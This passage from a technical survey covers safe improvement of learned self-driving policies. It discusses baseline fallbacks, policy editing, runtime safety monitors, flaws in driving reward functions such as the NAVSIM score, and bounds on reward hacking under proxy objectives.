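*Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (2021), by Cao, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, applies the idea of falling back on the baseline to driving. The learned policy intervenes only when a rule-based driver seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. The group tested this at a simulated roundabout.

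The group published a version of confidence-aware learning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The news site Ukranews reported that the researchers tested the technology in simulation and on roads, and that performance kept improving as the cars drove further and collected more data. The team leader, Yang Diange, said that vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics used it. This is evidence that the system can run on real cars, but the report gives no crash rates or other figures for those vehicles that would show whether it made them safer.

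*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method from the same group in more detail. The test is similar to the hesitant car's problem: a simulated car makes an unprotected left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights, while the surrounding cars respond to it with randomly varied driving styles.

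The baseline is an uncertified rule-based planner. Ten times a second, it generates seven possible paths, discards any it predicts will cause a collision, and chooses the remaining path that scores best on comfort, speed and position. If no path remains, it brakes.

Alongside this planner, ten neural networks estimate how well each action would turn out. Each network trains on a different random sample of the data, so disagreement between them suggests the data are too sparse. The car uses the learned action only if enough networks rate it above the baseline's action and its average rating is at least as high as that of the baseline's action. The training data must also include both actions often enough in similar situations.

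The networks estimate what would happen if the car took one action and then followed the baseline. Expected reward can't fall if the chosen actions' average advantage over the baseline is not negative in any situation, an old result that Schulman and colleagues also use. So if the networks' estimates were exact, the combined policy could not do worse than the baseline in expected reward.

The ratings are only estimates, however. Ten networks can agree and still be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues set the required level of agreement by hand. The variance between the networks was 0.005 in a situation that training had covered 431 times and 0.017 in one it had never covered. The variance was higher in the unfamiliar situation, as it should be, but this doesn't provide a known probability of error.

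During training, the combined policy's success rate with the fallback rose from 67.2 to 94.8 percent, each measured over 1,000 attempts. It beat the baseline at every stage tested. A learned policy without the fallback did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 training steps, so the fallback was most useful early on.

The success rate still doesn't show whether the policy is safe, because it counts a collision and a car stuck for five seconds as equally bad. For example, the first figure would fit a policy that got stuck in 30 percent of attempts and collided in 2.8 percent, while the second would fit one that never got stuck but collided in 5.2 percent. In this hypothetical case, success would rise sharply even though collisions nearly doubled. A team trying to reduce hesitation should therefore report the two failures separately and apply any guarantee to collisions alone.

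### When the assumptions fail

A ratio cap requires exact baseline probabilities, and it rules out any change to a baseline that always chooses the same action. A team with only recordings, for example of human drivers, has to estimate the probabilities. Simão and colleagues show that safe policy improvement still works in this case, but with an additional possible loss of

(2R/(1 − γ)) · √((3·S·A + 4 ln(1/δ'))/(2n)),

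where n is the number of recorded drives, R is the largest reward for a single step and δ' controls the additional chance of error. For the same tiny driving problem, 10,000 drives and δ' = 0.025 give a loss of about 110R. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100R, so this guarantee is also uninformative.

The ratio bound also needs a limit on the length of the drive. A policy that usually finishes in nine seconds may occasionally wait two minutes for a gap, and at ten decisions a second, a cap of 1.05 would then multiply the bound by 1.05^1,200, or about 10^25. Making decisions less often reduces T, as in the robot experiment. With one decision a second, nine seconds at the same cap multiply the bound by only 1.6. But the policy then has fewer chances to differ from the baseline, and it responds more slowly to traffic unless a separate controller handles sudden hazards.

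Like the baseline's own bound, these guarantees lapse if traffic starts to respond differently. The theorem of Cloete and colleagues can allow for a limited change, but the effect compounds over successive decisions. If changes in traffic can make any response up to 1.02 times as probable, and the policy cap is 1.05, the bound is multiplied by about 480 over 90 decisions, compared with about 80 for the policy alone. The team would need a reason to believe the 1.02 figure, since driving the old policy in the old traffic can't establish it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* that safe policy improvement may become unreliable when conditions change severely.

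The learned policy can itself change how other drivers respond to the car. The baseline's drives may already include oncoming drivers braking when the car starts to turn. But drivers who meet an assertive car every day may learn to expect it to go. Some may slow down earlier, and others may speed up to close the gap. Neither habit would have developed around a car that nearly always waited.

A software update can also change other cars in the same fleet. When two updated cars meet, the probability of any given sequence of events is multiplied by the policy ratios of both. If each car makes 90 decisions and each ratio is capped at 1.05, the bound is about 6,500 times the baseline probability, compared with 80 times for a single updated car. A guarantee calculated for one updated car in unchanged traffic therefore doesn't cover an update to the whole fleet.

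## Restricting the situations in which the policy may deviate

A penalty or cap that applies everywhere has to be loose enough to allow the one change the team wants, so it is just as loose in every other situation. The team can instead allow no deviation in most situations and a large deviation in a few.

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Yang Guan and Shengbo Eben Li allow changes to the baseline policy only where it is heading for a failure that other actions can still prevent. Their baseline is an ordinary neural driving model, not a certified one, and it fails often enough that there are many failures to correct.

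### Finding where the baseline needs help

The method divides situations using two sets. The feasible set contains every situation from which the baseline, driving on its own, never collides or leaves the drivable area. The recoverable set contains situations outside the feasible set from which actions other than the baseline's can still bring the car safely back into it.

Suppose a baseline always brakes at 3 m/s² for a stopped vehicle, although the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 15 m/s, the baseline needs 37.5 metres to stop, while full braking needs about 19. If the stopped vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the situation is feasible. At 35 metres it is recoverable, and at 15 metres no amount of braking prevents a crash. From 35 metres, the correction needs full braking for only 2.5 metres, which takes less than 0.2 seconds. The baseline's gentler braking can then stop the car in the remaining distance.

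Guan and Li find the feasible set by elimination. They start with every situation that is currently safe and remove any from which the baseline's next action leads to an unsafe one. Then they remove any from which the next action leads to a situation already removed, and so on. After k rounds, the baseline can drive safely for at least k steps from any situation that remains.

For the recoverable set, each situation gets a score of β^T, where T is the number of steps the car needs to return to the feasible set and β is slightly below one. The score is zero if the car fails first or never returns. Training alternates between estimating these scores and changing the correction to raise them, which favours the fastest safe return.

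The edited policy's output is

b(s) + g(s) · δ(s),

where b(s) is the path the baseline plans in situation s, δ(s) is a correction from a second network, and g(s) is a gate that equals either 0 or 1. The baseline's parameters stay frozen, so with the gate closed the car drives exactly as before.

Two more networks estimate feasibility, F, and recoverability, G, on scales from 0 to 1. The gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it closes when F rises above 0.9. The wide gap between the two F thresholds keeps the gate from switching rapidly when the estimate fluctuates. Once the gate is open, the correction can shift the planned path over about the next two seconds, and it fades to zero before three seconds.

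In one scenario from recorded driving, the car approached a red light as another vehicle pulled in from the side. Under the baseline, the car kept slowing down and hit the other vehicle. In the edited version, the gate opened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed the vehicle with 53 centimetres of clearance. Removing either of the first two corrections brought the collision back.

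The other vehicle followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so this near miss is weak evidence of what would happen with a real driver. The definition of safety also leaves out traffic signals, so the correction could speed the car up towards a red light.

### Results on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates driving from recorded city traffic. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same training data but updated all of the baseline's parameters. A scenario counts as unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area.

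| Result | Baseline | Policy editing | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | – | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, out of 1,464 | – | 1,451 | 871 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe | – | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The two methods repaired almost the same number of failures, but ordinary training caused so many new ones that total failures tripled. The 48 percent reduction in safety incidents given in the paper's abstract is the share of unsafe scenarios that policy editing repaired. Including the 13 new failures it caused, the net reduction is 43 percent.

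The comparison policy trained only on scenarios in which the baseline had failed, so it had few examples of the good driving it needed to preserve. Guan and Li describe no KL penalty or other deviation limit for it. The result is good evidence against unrestricted retraining, but it doesn't show whether editing would beat a well-tuned penalty.

The gate opened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. In the other 42, the baseline failed without any correction. The gate also opened in about 85 of the safe scenarios. The edited policy copies the baseline whenever the gate is closed, so all 13 new failures should have come from those 85. Unnecessary intervention therefore made about 15 percent of those scenarios unsafe.

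The failures that editing causes are a bigger problem for a better baseline. The test set includes many rare and hazardous scenarios, and the baseline failed in 14 percent of them. If editing repaired and caused failures at the same rates elsewhere, it would reduce total failures only for a baseline that fails in more than about 1.8 percent of drives. For a baseline that fails once in 1,000 drives, editing would prevent about 0.5 failures per 1,000 drives and cause about 9. The gate would probably open less often in ordinary traffic, but a team with a certified baseline would have to measure this before turning the corrections on.

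### What the theorem assumes

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe if every disturbance leaves the car in either the feasible or the recoverable set. The baseline is safe by definition in the feasible set. If the car is in the recoverable set, the gate opens immediately and the best correction brings the car back before it can fail.

The proof assumes that the gate identifies both sets exactly and that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the current situation and the car's action determine what happens next. An oncoming driver who may or may not brake violates the second assumption, unless the description of the situation somehow includes the driver's intentions.

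In the implementation, the networks only estimate the two sets. To train the feasibility network, Guan and Li ran the baseline in simulation and labelled every moment of a drive "feasible" if the drive ended without a failure. If the car failed, they labelled every earlier moment "infeasible", including ordinary driving many seconds before the failure. They also labelled a drive "feasible" if it would have failed just after the simulation ended. The gate opened in 6 percent of the drives that the baseline completes safely. With exact sets, it would almost never open in such drives.

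Even an exact gate would not prevent some avoidable crashes, because a situation counts as recoverable only if the car can get back to where the baseline drives well. In a simplified motorway example, a different policy could drive safely from some positions on an on-ramp, but the car could not get from them to the baseline's feasible set. The method does not correct the car in those positions. A real system would need another fallback for these cases, such as pulling over.

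### How much of the old evidence still applies

A gate also makes it easier to reuse the baseline's test results. Until the gate first opens, the edited policy and the baseline drive identically, so

violation probability of edited policy ≤ violation probability of baseline + probability that the gate opens during a drive.

This bound isn't multiplied by another factor at every decision, unlike the bound from policy ratios. The team can also estimate the last term with the correction turned off, by running the gate while the baseline drives and recording when it would have opened.

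Suppose the gate would have opened in 5 of 10,000 clean drives. At the confidence level used earlier, the probability of opening is at most 0.0028. Adding the baseline's 0.0016 gives an upper bound of 0.0044 on the edited policy's probability of a violation, even if every correction ends in one. The team must finalize the gate before collecting these drives, because tuning it on them could make it seem to open less often than it does.

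This helps with rare emergencies but not with the hesitant car. Its gate would have to open at unprotected turns, and most drives may include one. The bound would then be close to 1. The team would need new tests of those turns but could still rely on the old results for the driving before them.

### Checking a learned policy while it drives

Engineers often pair a complex controller with a simpler one they trust more. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, safe controller when the system is in danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally intended for testing new controllers safely and updating controllers on a running system. *Certified Control*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a similar design in the Boeing 777, where a second controller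 based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits while a more complex one serves as the main controller.

In the Simplex arrangement, the learned policy drives and the baseline takes over when a monitor switches to it. Policy editing reverses these roles, so the baseline drives and a learned correction takes over. A team with a certified baseline might prefer Simplex, but the monitor then has to switch while the baseline can still recover.

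In a car, the monitor also has to detect what is on the road, and perception is harder to verify than control. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't be simple enough to verify while also avoiding needless interventions and catching real dangers. For example, a monitor might use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In snow, it may brake for snowflakes if it reacts to a few nearby reflections, or miss a motorcycle if it requires many. Software that reliably distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles is likely to be too complex to verify.

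Certified control instead leaves the difficult interpretation to the main system and has the monitor check the result. The main system removes the sensor points it classifies as snow and submits the rest as a certificate. The sensor digitally signs each point so that the software can't invent any. Each point is evidence that the straight line between it and the sensor is clear. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane, and that they are close enough together to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow, the missing points leave a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

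The researchers formally verified the monitor, which had only 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin object. At an unprotected turn, it would also have to include evidence about approaching traffic, because a lane that is clear now may be occupied in three seconds.

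In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues verified a monitor for a network that steers an off-road vehicle between points on a planned path. Their computer-checked proof shows that safe actions keep the vehicle in safe states, and that every safe state offers a safe action until the vehicle reaches the next point. A program converts the proof into inequalities, and the monitor substitutes a safe action if the network's output does not satisfy these inequalities.

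The monitor worked in a simple simulation but could not yet be used on the real vehicle. The proof treats the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly, but the real vehicle was much less responsive. It also covers only whether the vehicle can follow its path, and leaves the safety of the path to a separate planner.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to a complete driving model but doesn't prove that the result is safe. The guard has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on the throttle, brake or steering. For example, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 20 metres from a speed of at most √(2 × 4 × 20), or 12.6 m/s. If the model's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces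 it with the closest command that satisfies all five rules. In simulation, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 percent without retraining the model.

### When taking over makes things worse

A monitor may detect danger too late, when no safe action is left. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a filter on learned policies for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The filter, which looks one step ahead, took an emergency action in 1,224 of 90,000 steps. In 812 of those cases, no available action satisfied the safety constraints, and in 439 of the 812 the gap was already too small. An adaptive version of the filter reduced the 439 to 276. None of these steps was a collision.

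Planning further ahead takes longer to compute. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) paired a learned policy with a safety controller that plans several steps ahead. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds, but the controller took an average of 0.39 seconds to check for a safe plan. At 8 m/s, the car travels about three metres in that time.

The fallback can also be wrong for the situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a monitor that can respond only with a full stop. Stopping would have helped little in the red-light scenario, where the car escaped by speeding up.

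If the hesitant baseline took over from a more assertive policy in the middle of a turn, it might stop in the oncoming lane. It seems a natural fallback because the team has already examined it, but it has seldom turned into a seven-second gap. Suppose such a turn takes three seconds and the baseline stops the car after 1.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h is then about 76 metres away and needs 53 metres to stop under the European condition described earlier, so its driver can avoid a collision if they are paying attention. Completing the turn would take another 1.5 seconds and wouldn't depend on anyone else's reactions.

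Most monitors also check only for immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an action can pass such a check and still leave the car unable to complete its trip.

A monitor that shares the policy's perception can make the same mistakes. Guan and Li's feasibility network takes the baseline's internal features as input, and the guard built by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues gets much of its scene description from the model it guards. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, the monitor may allow an action that hits the cyclist. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard reduces this risk by also braking when radar alone detects a solid object on the planned path.

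Bansal and colleagues prove that this kind of sharing can destroy a safety guarantee. Suppose a fault early in the processing causes the main obstacle detector to miss something. A monitor with its own verified detector still catches the obstacle. If the monitor also uses the faulty output, the error gets through with probability

f₁ · f₃,

where f₁ is the probability that the missed obstacle leads to a bad action and f₃ is the probability that the fault spreads to the monitor. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, a monitor that used to stop all such errors now misses one in ten.

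They do let the monitor use the main system's lane detection, which they treat as independent of obstacle detection. In their test system, both outputs come from one network fed by the same sensors, so independence is a strong assumption. The guarantee also requires working sensors and obstacles that don't move towards the car, which excludes oncoming traffic.

Simulation can entirely hide the problem of perception errors. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the simulator gives the fallback planner the exact positions of other road users, so the planner never makes such errors.

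Commercial systems also use separate checks, but published descriptions don't always show how independent those checks are. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard layer that verifies the learned model's planned paths. The underlying model that produces those paths also generates signals for validating them, and Waymo doesn't say how heavily the layer relies on these signals. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving model with what it calls a safety-certified perception and planning system. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design, and NVIDIA describes the second system as providing redundancy in both sensing and planning.

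Switching to a safety controller can slow the car sharply, even when it prevents an accident. In a simulated roundabout with an icy patch, the car skidded out of its lane and stayed out under the learned policy of Zhou and colleagues. Their safety controller brought the car back, but the car slowed to 1.2 m/s at one point, compared with a minimum of 5.2 m/s under the learned policy alone.

They then retrained the policy to need fewer interventions. One version learned only from the safety controller's actions. It returned to the lane after skidding, but when the researchers removed the ice, it cut across the inside of the lane. They trained another version to also stay as close as possible to the original policy. It recovered from the skid without help, never dropped below 5.2 m/s, and kept to its lane once the ice was gone.

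## Checking whether the training objective measures safety

A deviation limit controls how far training can move a policy, while the training objective determines the direction. In the earlier example, taking a seven-second gap adds 0.2 to the hesitant car's reward for the time saved. If a crash subtracts 1, going has a higher expected reward than waiting unless it raises the chance of a crash by more than 20 percentage points. The team would have to subtract 200,000 per crash for one extra crash in a million turns to cancel out the reward for saving time.

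### What training maximises

The simplest objectives are sparse, meaning they are zero at most moments. One example is the plain reward of Cornelisse and colleagues, which is unaffected by near misses.

Many developers therefore use an objective that adds up more terms. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) give their policy 1 point for reaching its goal. They subtract points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh braking and driving the wrong way, and add a small amount for moving along the lane. In their careful-driving setting, they subtract 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed.

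Time to collision scores near misses by dividing the distance to another road user by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres away closing at 10 m/s and a car 4 metres away closing at 2 m/s both have a time to collision of two seconds, although the second crash would do far less damage.

Developers can also reuse a benchmark's score as the reward, or train a second network on human preferences to rate drives, as Yang and colleagues describe.

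### The NAVSIM score

One benchmark score that developers use as a reward is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, from *NAVSIM* (2024). The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. A controller then steers a simulated car along the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0 if it does, with a softer penalty for hitting a static object.
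- DAC is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable area, and 0 otherwise.
- EP is the car's progress along its route, compared with that of a rule-based planner.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise.
- C measures comfort.

The original formula has no term for running a red light or driving on the wrong side. The extended version, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out in full, adds both:

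EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16.

DDC covers driving direction, TLC covers traffic lights, LK covers lane keeping, and EC covers a second aspect of comfort. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), DDC is 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way driving, 0.5 between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. The extended score also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains.

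We compare two invented plans for an unprotected turn that the rule-based planner would make without waiting. In the first, the car waits and makes no progress. In the second, it turns and clears the oncoming lane when the next car is two seconds away, which we assume just passes the TTC check. At 50 km/h, this gap violates the European condition described earlier, which requires about 3.8 seconds. The table adds a variant of the second plan that cuts closer and fails the TTC check. None of the three plans causes a collision, and all get full marks for everything except progress and TTC.

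| Plan | PDMS | Extended PDMS | PDMS with weights 6, 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Turn, just passing the TTC check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn, failing the TTC check | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The risky turn gets a perfect score, and even the plan that fails the TTC check scores the same as waiting. In the last column, which uses weights of 6 for progress, 4 for TTC and 2 for comfort, the plan that fails the TTC check scores higher than waiting. According to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), the Qwen-Drive model uses these weights in its reward, along with a term for staying near the recorded path, which the column leaves out.

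*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human drivers in the recordings score 94.8 out of 100. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping enough time to collision, and lose points almost entirely on progress. Apart from a tenth of a point for comfort, a policy can therefore outscore them only by getting further in four seconds.

In results collected by Yang and colleagues, the model EvaDrive scored 94.9, slightly above the humans, but completed only 40 percent of its routes on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in which traffic reacts to the car. AutoVLA scored lower, at 89.1, but completed 58 percent. Each model's two figures may come from separately trained versions, so the comparison is only rough.

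### The drunk teenager test

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested the rewards researchers were using. It reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to estimate the total reward for a whole drive. It then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine rewards, the car that crashed earned more than the parked car.

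They then calculated how often a car could crash before its expected reward fell to that of a parked car. If a successful trip earns S, a crash K and staying parked P, the two tie at the crash probability q that solves

(1 − q) · S + q · K = P.

Knox and colleagues converted the answers into distances between crashes and compared them with US drivers. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine was for a racing game, and the drunk-driving figure is a rough estimate, but with a gap this large the estimate could be far off without changing the finding.

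Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can teach an untrained policy never to move, which is the usual objection to using one. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well or raising the penalty gradually. A team refining an existing baseline already has such a policy, so it has less reason to keep the penalty small.

Newer objectives fail the same test. The values in this table cover a single trip or scene, leave out discounting and small terms, and give every drive without a crash the maximum score. For the weighted sum, the crash happens at 10 m/s.

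| Objective | Parked car | Successful drive | Crash | Crash rate that ties with parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward, Cornelisse and colleagues | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Weighted sum, Rowe and colleagues | 0 | 1 | −4 | 20% |
| PDMS | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 42% |
| Extended PDMS | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 31% |

PDMS fixes the first problem that Knox and colleagues found. Because the formula multiplies by NC, a crash into another vehicle scores zero and can never score higher than staying parked. But the benchmark averages over scenes, so good progress in some scenes can make up for crashes in others. Published policies crash far less often than the last column allows, partly because most begin by imitating people, but the objective would still reward a few more crashes if they came with enough extra progress.

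*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that developers were still paying too little attention to reward design. However, some documentation has improved. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, while Rowe and colleagues publish all four.

### Recent cases

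Rowe and colleagues compared two versions of a driving model called DrivoR, one trained to imitate people and the other trained through self-play. They tested both in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes as realistic camera images. In the hardest tier, where other vehicles are most aggressive, the imitation version scored 32.5 and the self-play version scored 21.6. The researchers watched the drives and saw that the imitation version tended to drive fast and so outran vehicles trying to hit it, while the self-play version gave way and often got stuck.

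Across all tiers, the imitation version collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the self-play version. A car has about seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. HUGSIM's score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of the scores for each moment. A collision at any speed sets that moment's score to zero, so a fast crash may not lower the overall score any more than a slow one.

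These speeds do not show how often each version crashed, and they cover all the tiers, not only the hardest. Over all tiers, the self-play version also had a slightly higher score, 38.5 against 35.7. The reward behind that score depends only weakly on collision speed. The penalty is 3.53 points for a collision at 5.27 m/s and 3.20 points for one at 1.95 m/s, a difference of 10 percent.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, used PDMS itself as the reward, with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Their system scored 88.8, compared with 88.0 for AutoVLA in their own tests. The gain came from progress and from staying on the road:

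| Component, out of 100 | CARE-Drive | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Time to collision | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| Progress | 84.0 | 81.4 |

The gap in total score could be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7. The two systems also differ in many ways besides their rewards. Compared with its starting point, CARE-Drive improved time to collision in 167 sampled scenes and worsened it in 84, so training on PDMS seems to have helped on balance.

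Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and leaving the road from the reward. On the test scenes, the average penalty for these failures was 0.0575 when they retrained the part of the system that chooses positions and 0.0585 when they retrained the part that chooses headings, compared with 0.0567 without the extra penalty in training. With the heading part retrained, slightly fewer scenes had collisions, but the number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. Adding a safety term to the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will do better on that term in new scenes.

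A score can also improve because the car hardly drives. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built simulated road users whose driving style an engineer can adjust. The "speed" setting uses a measure that penalises motion, so a higher value means slower driving. An early version of the model raised this measure by 51.3, and the final version raised it by only 8.15. But in the early version, 76 percent of the road users had stalled, and average speed fell to 61 percent of the average in the recordings. In the final version, 65 percent had stalled, and average speed was 95 percent of the recorded average.

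These road users learned from recordings, but training with a reward can produce the same result. If the hesitant car's team rewarded it for staying far from oncoming traffic, the car could get a high reward by never turning.

### Why objectives miss danger

Some objectives leave out certain harms. PDMS has no term for making an oncoming driver brake, and the plain reward has no term for passengers' fear when the car brakes late. An objective can also include a harm without accounting for its severity. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes how PDMS gives a softer penalty for hitting static objects, regardless of the car's speed.

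An objective can include every harm and still set the wrong trade-off between them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving 20 seconds at a junction is worth about 11 cents, which would justify an extra risk of death of about 1 in 100 million. If ten people are queuing behind, the justified risk is closer to 1 in 10 million. People may dispute these values, but expressing them in money makes them explicit.

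Rewarding closeness to a human driver's path creates a different problem, because it treats errors of the same distance as equal even when one is more dangerous. Shang and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. If the human stops behind another car, a plan that stops two metres further forward may hit it, while one that stops two metres further back is usually safe.

Errors in the simulator can make a dangerous action look safe. Rowe and colleagues' training simulator represents other vehicles as simple boxes and leaves out debris, weather and lighting, so training in it doesn't teach a policy to slow down for rain.

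Replayed traffic can lead a test to overstate or understate danger. It overstates danger when the replayed vehicles cannot brake for the car, as in the self-play tests described earlier. To avoid blaming the car for such collisions, NAVSIM ignores some of them, for example when the car is stationary. But then a car that stops halfway across the oncoming lane may lose no points when another vehicle hits it.

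Some dangers are too rare to appear in training. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 turns. There is about a 90 percent chance that this never happens in 10,000 training turns. If it never happens, even a very large penalty for hitting the child has no effect on what the policy learns. Slowing down near parked vans only loses time in those turns, so training will tend to remove this habit, which the baseline may have learned from careful human drivers.

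### How to audit an objective

The team can begin before any training, by scoring drives whose order is not in dispute. For an unprotected turn, reviewers might agree on this order, from best to worst:

1. The car clears the lane with four seconds to spare.
2. The car waits at the line.
3. The car clears the lane with two seconds to spare.
4. The car stops halfway across, and the oncoming driver manages to stop.
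5. The oncoming vehicle hits the car at 5 m/s.
6. The oncoming vehicle hits the car at 15 m/s.

Every pair that the objective puts in a different order reveals a flaw in the objective. Under the assumptions used above, PDMS gives the third drive the same score as the first and a higher score than the second. If the car is at fault in both crashes, both of those drives score zero. Knox and colleagues suggest a related test for habits that appear during training. The team takes a drive that shows the habit, changes it just enough to remove the habit, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the objective encourages the habit.

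The team then compares the objective with independent safety measures on the baseline's own drives. At a turn, these could include the time to spare before the next car arrives, the hardest braking by any other driver, and the speed of any impact. The team scores each measure so that higher means safer, then calculates its correlation with the objective. A correlation of 1 means that the objective and the measure rise and fall together, and 0 means that the objective gives no such information about safety.

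The team should calculate this correlation separately for each type of situation. Drives are both safe and quick on empty roads and neither in heavy traffic, so the overall correlation may be high even if the quickest turns at any one junction are the most dangerous. The component scores for every scene are also worth keeping. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the PDMS formula to dataset averages. For CARE-Drive, that would give 86.2 instead of the true 88.8.

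A high correlation on the baseline's drives is weak evidence about behaviour that the baseline avoids. In most of the hesitant car's drives, it had plenty of time and a higher score might reflect smoother and safer driving, but in its few seven-second turns, a higher score might reflect cutting closer to the oncoming car. Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy by its correlation under the baseline, so the team has to repeat the measurement on the learned policy's drives. If the correlation has fallen, or the objective has improved while the safety measures have worsened, the team should stop training and correct the objective.

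This comparison works only if the team keeps some safety measures out of training, because the choice of measure can change the result. When Lu and colleagues set their road users to keep to the road more closely, the measure used in training improved by 0.61. A more direct measure of leaving the road got slightly worse, by 0.12, and one based on distance from the lane centre did not change.

A measure also stops being independent if the team uses it to choose between policies. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the policy drove well enough. Ma and colleagues disclose that their final system inherited design choices guided by results on a small test set. The team should therefore reserve at least one measure for the final policy and decide in advance what result would rule that policy out.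 That measure should come from track or road tests, because any measure calculated in the training simulator shares the simulator's errors.

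## Whether a deviation limit protects against a wrong objective

An audit won't find every flaw in an objective. If the hesitant car's reward still favours something dangerous, a deviation limit may keep the policy from learning to do it. How well this works depends on the kind of limit and on how the reward relates to what the team wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy objective by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a score that tracks their real goal, the true reward, under that behaviour. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation r above zero with the true reward over the situations and actions that the baseline produces, but the two can differ by any amount elsewhere.

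Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on a proxy correlated with the true reward earns less true reward than the baseline. Training on the true reward with its sign reversed would also make driving worse, but this isn't reward hacking, because nobody would choose it as a proxy. A policy that improves only slightly on the baseline isn't hacking either, since the team is still better off.

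### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Each gain is the learned policy's average reward minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the baseline. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The theorem applies only if the learned policy does nothing that the baseline never does.

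The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the baseline, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore explain at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

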